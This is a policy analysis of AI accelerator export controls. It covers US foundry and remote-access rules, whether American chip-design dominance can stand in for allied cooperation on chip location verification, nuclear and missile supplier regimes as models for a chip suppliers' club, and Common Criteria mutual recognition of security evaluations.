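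The former partners' companies no longer have to make the promises the diffusion rule required to buy chips, but they now need American permission to rent large numbers of them to Chinese customers. Japan's controls on services mainly concern weapons, and Dutch controls are similarly limited, so neither government could easily enforce the same restriction under its own law.

### Why the tiers did not last

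The United States could act quickly because it did not need anyone's consent. American officials studied the problem for about a year, and the 2025 rule was legally in effect the day they announced it. The 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS released it, while a change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list can take three years.

The tiers were equally easy to drop, because no other state had passed a law that depended on them and no partner could hold the United States to an agreement. The 18 favoured states had little reason to defend the tiers, since their companies could buy chips with or without them, and about 120 other countries had a reason to want them gone. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls of 2023 had a firmer basis in national law, and both governments have kept and extended them during two American presidencies.

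The comparison is not quite fair to the diffusion rule, which appeared in the last week of an administration and faced opposition from the most valuable American chip company. A new president might have dropped it even if allies had helped write it. The rule might also have met less resistance if it had set clearer criteria for joining the top group or treated the EU as a single unit, so its repeal is stronger evidence against issuing tiers without allied support than against tiers in general.

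The repeal also came too early to show whether the security conditions would have worked. BIS abandoned enforcement eight months before companies had to have tamper protection in place, and any company that had already started work on it lost the reward. If the United States again offers more chips in return for location checks, foreign companies may wait to see whether the offer still stands after the next election before spending money on the checks.

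## Whether American dominance in chip design makes allied agreement unnecessary

The United States might be able to put location checks in most of the world's accelerators without any ally changing its law. American companies design nearly all the accelerators sold in large numbers outside China, so a rule binding those companies would also cover the chips they sell to customers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. An American rule on chip factories already applies to foreign designers. Dominance in design helps much less with inspections, customs checks and prosecutions, which depend on the governments of the places where the chips are.

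### The case for acting alone

Nvidia is the largest designer of accelerators, and its main rivals, AMD, Google and Amazon, are American too. Their exact shares depend on whether one counts revenue, chips or computing power, partly because Google and Amazon run many of their chips in their own data centres. No designer outside the United States and China works on a similar scale. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPU is about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia sells more than Google does.

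American strength extends beyond design. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix rely heavily on equipment from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (Liu 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). A foreign company trying to escape an American chip rule would therefore have to replace its factory's tools as well as its chip supplier.

Enforcement is easier because there are so few companies to supervise. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

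Nvidia has already shown how location checks could be required without allied agreement, by making specialist cloud providers abroad use its location tool without asking their governments. Customers who dislike the tool can still buy from AMD, but they would have few other suppliers if Congress imposed the same duty on every American chip designer.

### How the foundry rule works

A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies have designed, and it often does not know how powerful they are. Its contract may forbid it to examine the design file, which is hard to interpret anyway. A dishonest customer can also order fairly modest pieces of silicon and have another firm combine them into one powerful product. In one case, the Chinese company Sophgo reportedly passed chips made by TSMC to Huawei.

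In January 2025, three months after those reports, BIS issued a rule that makes foundries presume the worst. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea makes a logic chip (one that processes data) with a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer.
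2. The foundry must presume that the chip is a controlled accelerator for data centres, even if the customer says it is for a phone.
3. The foundry can drop the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorized", because BIS considers such designers likely to describe their chips honestly.
4. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and other embargoed destinations, and certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
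5. If none of this applies, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled accelerator and get any licence that an accelerator would need.

BIS estimates the number of transistors from the area of the silicon and the density that the manufacturing process allows:

transistors = density × area, added up over every piece of silicon in the package

A 250-square-millimetre chip made with a process that can fit 130 million transistors into each square millimetre counts as having 32.5 billion transistors, regardless of how many the designer used. It exceeds the limit today but would be within the limit in 2027 if it had no high-bandwidth memory. The foundry can check the chip's area and the process's transistor density without trusting its customer.

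### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that American officials have vetted, considering each company's compliance record, its ownership and the export controls of its home country. The original list had 33 names, none of them South Korean. Twenty-six were American, counting the US arm of Britain's BAE Systems. The other seven were Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, Nokia of Finland, Mitsubishi and Sony of Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan.

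Authorized status is temporary and depends on where a company has its headquarters. Designers from Taiwan and from two groups of countries that include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea qualify, as long as they have no parent company in China or another embargoed country. They must answer a questionnaire for the foundry, and the foundry reports to BIS every quarter what it made for them and how much.

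BIS originally planned to end automatic authorization in April 2026. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), it moved the date to 31 December and predicted that the extra time would lead to about 20 more approved designers. After that date, a company can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A South Korean designer that uses a Samsung factory in South Korea will then need US approval to keep its status.

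The November 2026 rule made the designer's home country matter more. According to The National Law Review, it closed the transistor-count route to designers based in, or owned by parties in, China, several other groups of restricted countries, and the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that BIS had just singled out over diversion. Those designers now generally have to be approved or authorized.

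It also created a licence requirement for actual accelerators. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs an American licence to deliver the chips anywhere in the world. The requirement covers transfers within a foreign country, so it appears to apply even when a Taiwanese factory delivers to a customer in Taipei.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that could no longer rent or smuggle accelerators might still design its own and have a foreign foundry make them.

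### The effect on Israel and on the foundries

Israel is an American partner with a substantial chip industry, but it is in neither of the favoured country groups. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot be authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Nvidia's large Israeli operation should be safe, because Nvidia is an approved designer. But TSMC could need a licence to send an independent Israeli start-up the chips that the start-up designed.

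This is the second American chip rule in two years to exclude Israel from the most trusted group. The first was the diffusion rule of January 2025, and Shilov reports in *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* that an Israeli market source called its limits "a major blow". Israel and Taiwan both follow Wassenaar's lists without being members, but BIS made special provision only for Taiwan. A government that adopts the same controls as the United States therefore cannot count on equal treatment for its companies.

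The foundries TSMC and Samsung immediately suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times. The suspended deliveries included phone chips, for which the newspaper expected the United States to grant licences after some delay. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, adds that TSMC also held back orders from some designers outside China. A source told Nikkei that the rule would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. TSMC had not confirmed the pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

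If the reports are accurate, they are the best evidence for the dominance argument, because two companies in allied countries changed whom they supplied within days even though neither Taiwan nor South Korea had passed a law.

US export controls also burden allied companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes fears in South Korea for Samsung's foundry business and for local packaging companies, which had used the transistor-count route to handle orders from third countries quickly. BIS had approved several of these companies, including Nepes and Doosan Tesna, less than two years earlier, and that approval is now worth less.

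It is also unclear how strictly BIS applied the rule before November. An August headline in Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, refers to a House member who wanted the government to enforce a Biden-era control on chipmakers' customer checks, apparently this rule.

### Accelerator designers outside the United States

Several allied companies do design accelerators:

- **South Korea.** Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips for running AI models in data centres.
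- **Japan.** Preferred Networks designs the MN-Core series, which it first built for its own supercomputers.
- **Taiwan.** MediaTek is best known for phone processors but has also worked with Google on TPUs.
- **Europe.** Graphcore is a British designer that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2024. Axelera AI, in the Netherlands, makes smaller chips, mainly for use outside large data centres.

Reliable shipment figures for these companies are scarce, but none is known to sell nearly as many chips as Nvidia or Google produces. Some of their chips may also fall below the thresholds in export rules. FuriosaAI advertises 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its RNGD chip, which gives the chip a TPP of 4,096. That is below the main American threshold of 4,800 and the higher South Korean one, although the separate American test for small, dense chips might still cover it.

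A location rule that bound only American designers would miss chips designed abroad. But foreign designers mostly depend on TSMC or Samsung, so BIS could reach them through the foundry rule, for instance by making a location feature a condition of approved status. It has not done so, and the existing conditions concern honest reporting and compliance with export controls. If BIS added such a condition, a designer's nationality would matter less than where its chips were made, and the main gap would be chips from Chinese factories.

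Such a condition might face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the November rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it that power, which suggests it once thought it needed legislation. A duty to keep checking a chip's location for years after a sale could raise similar doubts, unless Congress wrote it into law or BIS attached it to a licence.

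### What the United States cannot do alone

A location feature is useful only if someone receives the signal, notices when it stops and can find out why. The division of tasks in the table is partly inferred from how the method works and from the limits of American jurisdiction.

| Task | What the United States can do alone | What depends on the government where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| Put a location feature in accelerators | Require it of American designers, and perhaps of foreign ones through the foundries | Very little |
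| Run landmark servers | Have a company rent space for them | Permission to operate, and protection from tampering |
| Inspect a data centre | Make access a condition of sale | Permission for American officials to work there |
| Trace a missing chip | Demand records from the exporter | Customs data and local company records |
| Stop a shipment or arrest a smuggler | Penalize the companies involved | Customs officers, police and courts |

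Checking a chip's location precisely requires a landmark server nearby, which may have to be on allied territory. If Japan refused to allow such servers, a company might check a data centre in Osaka from Guam, an American territory about 2,540 km away. Even over a direct fibre, the reply would take about 25 milliseconds. If the verifier assumed that signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, that delay would show only that the chip was within about 3,800 km of Guam, a range that includes Shanghai, about 3,100 km away. A server in Osaka could rule out Shanghai because a chip nearby would reply much sooner.

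Japan would probably not object to a few rented servers, but the location check would depend on Japan continuing to allow them. A less friendly government could seize a server or interfere with its timings.

Belfield also expects that auditors may need to visit data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with location tracking. An exporter can include a right of access in its contract, but would have to enforce it in a local court. Governments can simply order data centres to open their records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia would have to share those figures before BIS could compare them with exporters' reports.

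American officials seem to recognize this dependence, since they have threatened other countries, which would be unnecessary if pressure on companies were enough. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system.

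### Leverage on both sides

The allies control things that American designers cannot easily replace, such as ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and South Korean high-bandwidth memory. An allied government could in theory limit access to these in response to an American chip rule it disliked. The threat would be hard to believe, because TSMC and SK Hynix earn much of their money from American accelerator designers.

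American pressure can be costly for the United States too. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the authorizations that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix freely send American equipment to their factories in China. Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants made about 15 per cent of the world's NAND memory, which keeps data without power, and 10 per cent of its DRAM, which holds data temporarily. Liu cites an analyst who warned that slow licensing could disrupt production and push up memory prices, which American buyers would also pay.

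An ally could resist by withholding cooperation, which would not lose its chip companies any sales. It could answer requests for customs data slowly, give smuggling cases a low priority or refuse visits by American inspectors. It could also forbid data centres to send information about their chips abroad, much as Britain and France ordered companies to ignore American sanctions in 1982. These steps could still provoke the penalties that BIS has listed.

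Buyers have leverage if they can turn to Chinese accelerators without American location features. At present that is a poor option for most of them, because Chinese factories get relatively few usable chips from their most advanced processes and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. A location feature need not slow a chip down, so an ordinary cloud company would gain little by accepting a weaker product to avoid it. A government that feared remote shutdown might still accept the weaker product.

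Allied policy partly caused the shortage of Chinese accelerators. Without the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, Chinese factories could buy better machines and would probably produce more chips. If an American rule annoyed the allies enough that they relaxed those controls, it could weaken the American dominance it relied on.

### When dominance is enough

The argument is strongest over the next two or three years. A major change to a chip's architecture usually takes that long, so a foreign company that decided today to compete with Nvidia by leaving out location checks would have little to sell before about 2029. It would also need a foundry not covered by American rules. Whether the argument holds after 2029 depends on how fast Chinese production grows and whether allied designers find large markets.

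American dominance in chip design is also enough if the rule is modest. Congress could require American designers to include a feature that signals roughly which country a chip is in, and make exporters report when the signal stops. Allies would not have to pass laws, because their companies would get the feature with the chips, as they already get Nvidia's software.

Foreign-designed chips could undermine a US-only rule even if their market share stayed small. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Google's TPUs alone would amount to about 8 million H100-equivalents a year. A foreign designer with a twentieth of that output would ship 400,000 a year, compared with Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China in total by the end of 2025. If the foreign chips had no location feature, smugglers would favor them. Washington would then have to extend its rule to foreign designers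 through the foundries or persuade the designers' governments to act.

American dominance in chip design is not enough for a rule whose main purpose is to recover diverted chips, punish smugglers or check what happens inside a data centre. It is also not enough if a host government, even one without a chip industry, bars landmark servers or the transfer of location data.

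## Nuclear and missile supplier groups as a model for a chip suppliers' club

The five supplier states could agree on conditions that every buyer of accelerators must accept. Suppliers of nuclear and missile technology have done this for decades through two informal groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The NSG is the closer model, because its members sell the most sensitive goods only to countries that accept international inspections. A chip suppliers' group could similarly require buyers to accept location verification.

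### Origins of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 bars its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

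The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not specify which equipment exports required safeguards. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces an account of how 15 supplier states worked this out in Vienna between 1971 and 1974. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export would trigger the need for safeguards. Each government accepted the list in an exchange of notes and applied it through its own law, so they needed no new treaty.

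India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The following year, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). The new group could include suppliers that had not joined the NPT. It published its guidelines in 1978, and governments including the United States and the Soviet Union submitted them to the IAEA (IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978)).

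The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members but no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website. A chip suppliers' group could also start at little cost by dividing such tasks among its members.

### What nuclear buyers have to accept

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set four main conditions for selling trigger-list goods to a state without nuclear weapons:

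- The buyer's government formally promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive.
- The country has placed all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, including those that have nothing to do with the sale.
- Its government protects the material and facilities against theft, to a level agreed with the supplier. The two sides also settle who is responsible during transport.
- Anyone who later receives the goods gives the same assurances. For the most sensitive goods, the original supplier must also consent to the resale.

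Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the buyer should arrange other checks. A buyer that refuses them should return the goods if the supplier asks. Suppliers should also encourage plant designs that make safeguards easier to apply, which is the closest nuclear precedent for building a location feature into a chip.

Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a second list for dual-use goods, such as precise machine tools and vacuum furnaces. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the end user must state what the goods are for and where they will be located. Members should also require a licence for unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for a nuclear explosive.

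Under the NSG's no-undercut rule, a member that refuses to license a dual-use item sends the others a denial notice, and they should not approve a transfer of such an item without first consulting that member. The rule is meant to stop a cautious government from losing the sale to a less cautious one. It is weaker than its name suggests, because the second government may still approve the sale after consulting. The NSG therefore falls between COCOM, where any member could veto a sale, and Wassenaar, where members only report afterwards that they approved a sale another member had refused.

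### The missile regime's two categories

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and has 35 members. Its Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and production facilities. According to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), the regime uses these two thresholds to define which missiles it counts as nuclear-capable. Category II covers less sensitive systems, parts and materials.

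Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime consider every sale case by case, but its guidelines create "a strong presumption to deny" sales of Category I items, whatever their purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the same presumption applies to any unmanned system, however small, if there is reason to believe the buyer will use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members share information about refusals so that none gains commercially from another's refusal.

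The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no inspectorate and does not require buyers to accept international safeguards, so it is a better model for deciding which sales to refuse than for monitoring goods after they are sold.

### How well the rules have held

The NSG's main achievement is its 1992 requirement that buyers place their whole nuclear programme under safeguards. Before then, a country could import a safeguarded reactor while running other facilities that inspectors never saw. Members tightened the rules partly because Iraq was found to have used unlisted dual-use goods in a secret weapons programme. NPT members endorsed the new requirement in 1995.

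The condition does not apply to contracts from before 3 April 1992 or, for countries that adopted the guidelines later, to agreements from before they did so. China joined the NSG in 2004 and has since built several reactors in Pakistan, which is outside the NPT and has unsafeguarded facilities. China says an agreement from before it joined covers the reactors. The United States argued that the later reactors needed a special exemption, but it could not stop the work.

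The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules in 2008. The United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All 45 members of the group had to agree. They discussed the proposal for two days in August and planned to consider a revised draft in September, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). They approved the exemption on 6 September. WILPF, a women's peace organization that opposed the deal, accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had objected.

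*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows sales only to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. NSG members took note of India's commitments to separate these facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with the group's. They also agreed to report approved sales to each other at every annual meeting. The waiver brought India closer to the suppliers' export rules, but it also rewarded the country whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. A chip group would face similar pressure to exempt valuable customers, such as the United Arab Emirates.

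The MTCR's drone rules show how a member can weaken a rule without changing its text. Members decide by consensus, but each applies the guidelines through its own licensing (Missile Technology Control Regime, 2017). The regime treats large drones like cruise missiles, so the American Reaper falls into Category I. The United States began proposing looser rules in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters of the change argued that foreign manufacturers were taking business from American ones.

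In July 2020 the United States announced its own interpretation of the MTCR rules (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that it would treat certain drones with top speeds below 800 km per hour as Category II. In September 2025 the United States went further, deciding to review advanced military drones as it does fighter jets, which the regime does not cover. The Jerusalem Post reports that this cleared the way for selling more than 100 drones to Saudi Arabia. The United States could also reinterpret the rules of a chip group, where it would have the most sales to gain from a generous interpretation.

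Russia belongs to both groups and can block changes to their rules. Technical updates have continued, as in Wassenaar. The NSG revised its guidelines in July 2023 and several documents on good practice since then.

### An example of chip-supplier guidelines

Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would deny large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement would develop in four phases: a chip registry, custody records with random audits, security features on the chips, and finally the denial of chips to countries outside the system.

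The example below is more modest, covering where chips are but not how the buyer's country regulates AI. It draws on the NSG and Belfield, but the combination and most of the numbers are only illustrative.

| Clause | What members would agree | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger list | The rules cover accelerators with a TPP of at least 4,800, and servers that contain them. | Current American threshold, used here as an illustration |
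| 2. Large sites | Clauses 5 and 6 apply once a site would hold more than 12 million TPP. | Figure from BIS's remote-access rule; Belfield also targets large quantities |
| 3. Registry | Every chip has a unique identity, and sellers record each transfer. | Belfield |
| 4. Location | Every chip proves its location to a landmark server once a week. | Location feature from Belfield; the weekly interval is an illustration |
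| 5. Government assurance | The host government allows landmark servers and inspections, and controls resale. | Adapted from the NSG |
| 6. Site security | The data centre meets an agreed standard, and the contract says who is responsible during shipping. | Adapted from the NSG |
| 7. Denial notices | A member that refuses a sale tells the others within 14 days, naming the buyer, its owners and the site. | NSG; the deadline and the details are illustrations |
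| 8. No undercutting | Members consult the state that refused before approving a similar sale. | NSG |
| 9. Missing chips | If a chip is silent for 30 days, the buyer must explain and allow an inspection. If it refuses, members suspend sales and ask for the chips back. | Adapted from the NSG; the deadline is an illustration |
| 10. Non-members | Countries that adopt the rules can buy under a general licence. Others need a licence for each sale and cannot have large sites. | Denial of large quantities from Belfield; the rest is an illustration |

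Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 H100s from a dealer in Japan. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the order totals about 31.7 million TPP and counts as a large site. Before approving the sale, Japan would ask the Malaysian government for the assurance in clause 5. The dealer would then record the chips in the registry. Under Belfield's plan, the last recorded holder is responsible if chips disappear, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customer.

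Suppose Japan refuses because it cannot establish who owns the cloud company. Japan would send a denial notice, and if the company placed the same order with a dealer in South Korea, officials there would have to consult Japan first. The notice has to name the owners because a smuggler can easily set up another shell company. South Korea could still approve the sale. A stricter clause could forbid it from doing so, but each member would then have a veto over the others' exports.

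Clause 8 would probably matter more for chipmaking machines than for accelerators, because firms from several member states compete to sell the machines to the same customers. Belfield would also restrict the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

For clause 10, the nuclear industry has suggested something similar to a general licence. The World Nuclear Association's *Good Practice in Nuclear Exports* proposes that companies be able to send reactors and components to other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without an individual licence if they notify the authorities.

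The club's rules would need a separate clause for existing contracts. The dispute over Pakistan suggests that members should publish a list of the contracts they exempt, with an end date for each.

### Where the analogy is weak

Nuclear suppliers sell a few large plants, mostly to governments and utilities, while chip companies sell millions of accelerators to private firms. Belfield points out that the most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would leave nearly all of the industry unaffected. But officials still could not review every chip sale, so they would have to license whole data centres and audit samples.

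Audit samples can be small. If 5 per cent of a large data centre's registered chips are missing and an auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 60 chips this is about 95 per cent. Detecting a loss of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 chips. The auditor would have to make each sampled chip sign a challenge, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

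The Missile Technology Control Regime can still use a range threshold of 300 km because distances do not change, but chip thresholds go out of date quickly. The H100 has over three times the total processing performance (TPP) of the A100, the previous generation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's last full review of its control lists took three years and produced 54 amendments, which would be too slow for chips. The five states could review the TPP threshold every year and let any four of them change it, while keeping unanimity for everything else. When the threshold rises, they should also keep requiring location verification for chips already sold, or that requirement could lapse as the supercomputer safeguards did in the 1990s.

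The Nuclear Suppliers Group can require safeguards because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exists to apply them. No such body exists for chips, and Belfield expects that building one could take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no standard agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Until such a body exists for chips, the suppliers would have to inspect data centres themselves or hire auditors, and buyers might suspect the inspectors of looking for trade secrets. Location signals would reduce the number of visits, but they reveal much less than nuclear safeguards do.

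None of the other four governments formally recognizes Taiwan as a state, and China would probably object if they admitted it as an equal member. The five could avoid a joint signature by publishing identical rules under their own laws, much as the nuclear suppliers did in 1974. Taiwan could instead follow the rules from outside, as Israel does with the MTCR, but it would have no vote on them, just as it has none on Wassenaar's lists. The club could also admit Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", the status it holds in the World Trade Organization.

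### The charge of a cartel

Countries outside the NSG have complained that it imposes rules they had no part in writing and tries to deprive them of nuclear technology. Developing countries have pressed this complaint at NPT conferences. In 1990 a conference committee asked suppliers to ensure their rules did not hamper peaceful nuclear programmes, and a chair's report in 2022 referred to developing states' right to "full access" to peaceful nuclear technology.

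The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and does not make joint decisions on licences. It says that members have refused exports to few NPT states, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Most members are major importers and have to give the same assurances as other importers. The group has grown from seven members to 48, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

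This is a fair answer to the accusation that suppliers restrict sales to enrich themselves, although the group gives no figures, and refusals exclude orders that buyers never placed because they expected to be turned down. It answers the complaint about exclusion less well, since outsiders still have no vote.

A chip group would be more exposed to both complaints. No treaty promises countries access to accelerators the way the NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five suppliers' companies would also compete with many of their customers in AI. Belfield expects critics to call such an agreement arrogant and unfair, and thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This argument is reasonable for countries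 that now struggle to get chips, but countries that buy them freely would only gain new obligations.

In return, the suppliers could accept the same location checks in their own data centres, which the American bill does not require, and promise such countries a decision on licence applications by a fixed deadline. The general licence in clause 10 would also help. The NSG, by contrast, gives no rights or privileges to outside countries that adopt its guidelines, so those countries have little to gain unless they hope to join.

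## Mutual recognition of security evaluations under the Common Criteria

A suppliers' group could require accelerators to resist tampering, but the requirement would mean little unless someone tested them. If each of the five supplier states insisted on its own tests, Nvidia would have to put every chip through five evaluations. Governments can already avoid this for other products by using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. An arrangement built on the standard commits its members to accept each other's certificates (mutual recognition). The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members, but Taiwan is not. Members only have to accept each other's certificates for fairly basic tests, and a location feature would need harder ones.

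Smugglers physically possess the chip, so they can attack it for as long as they like. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that security features of this kind must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states.

### How an evaluation works

The United States, Canada and several European countries merged their separate security standards into the Common Criteria in the 1990s. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) describes the two documents from which an evaluation starts. A protection profile sets out the threats and security requirements for a category of products, such as passport chips. A security target describes one product's purpose, the threats it faces and how it counters them. Makers can base their security targets on the same protection profile,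 which lets buyers compare competing products.

The maker then hires a licensed laboratory to examine the product against its security target. A national certifier, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. This review matters because the maker pays the laboratory and may prefer a lenient one.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and indicates how capable an attacker the laboratory simulated. EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2, which assumes an attacker with basic ability. AVA_VAN.5 assumes one with a lot of expertise, time and equipment.

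A maker can combine a moderate assurance level (EAL) with a harder attack test (AVA_VAN), and certifiers mark this combination with a plus sign. For example, sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, from a database of evaluated products, shows that France certified a security chip by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4. For a location feature, the AVA_VAN number would matter more than the EAL.

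### What members accept from each other

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Half issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. The number may have grown since, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026) lists a signing by new members in Rome on 29 September 2026.

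Members revised the arrangement in September 2014. They now recognize two main kinds of product certificate, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The first covers evaluations up to EAL2, and the second covers products that meet a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of officials, companies and laboratories writes for a type of product. Other members should treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2 if the product does not meet a collaborative profile, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

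The revision had a reasonable purpose, which the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* describes as raising the security of ordinary commercial products without seriously affecting their price or delaying their sale. Collaborative profiles were supposed to lead two laboratories testing the same product to the same conclusion. But the revision means that the United States could recognize a chip as having passed only a basic test even if it had withstood months of expert attack in a Dutch laboratory.

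European governments went further among themselves under an agreement called SOG-IS. SOG-IS (2010) has an annex on "technical domains", which are product types that need specialized testing methods. One domain covers smart cards and similar devices, including security chips, and another covers hardware in a protective casing, such as payment terminals. European laboratories developed shared methods for attacking these products, which gave governments more reason to trust each other's results.

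The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC. It forbids manufacturers from assessing their own products and requires certifiers that issue certificates at its "high" assurance level to undergo peer assessment. *One Year of EUCC*, by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, reports that the national schemes stopped issuing new certificates in March 2026.

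| | CCRA since 2014 | SOG-IS | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the certificates | 36 states as of August 2025 | A group of European states | All EU member states |
| Usual limit without a shared profile or technical domain | EAL2 | EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3, with exceptions |
| Highest level | EAL4, with a collaborative profile | EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 |

Even with a collaborative profile, the CCRA recognizes evaluations only up to a level well below the hardest attack tests. For a location feature that must withstand attacks by a state, the five governments would need a separate, further-reaching agreement, like the one European countries made for smart cards.

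### Where the five states stand

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* names the national certifiers.

| | Position in the CCRA | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues and accepts certificates | National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), in the Defense Department |
| Netherlands | Issues and accepts certificates | A scheme operated by the company TrustCB |
| Japan | Issues and accepts certificates | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) |
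| South Korea | Issues and accepts certificates | IT Security Certification Center |
| Taiwan | Not a member | None recognized under the CCRA |

Malaysia and Singapore also issue certificates, and Indonesia accepts them. The CCRA therefore includes several of the countries that smugglers move chips through, although Thailand is not on the Common Criteria member list as of January 2026.

Taiwan has been unable to join for political reasons, according to 李 (2015), an official at its telecommunications regulator, who recommended in *出席 2015 年第 16 屆國際共同準則（ICCC）研討會* that it keep attending the technical meetings. The regulator had already modelled part of its test specifications on the Common Criteria. Taiwan now runs a security certification for communications equipment with two accredited laboratories, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Certification of Information and Communications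 Equipment*.

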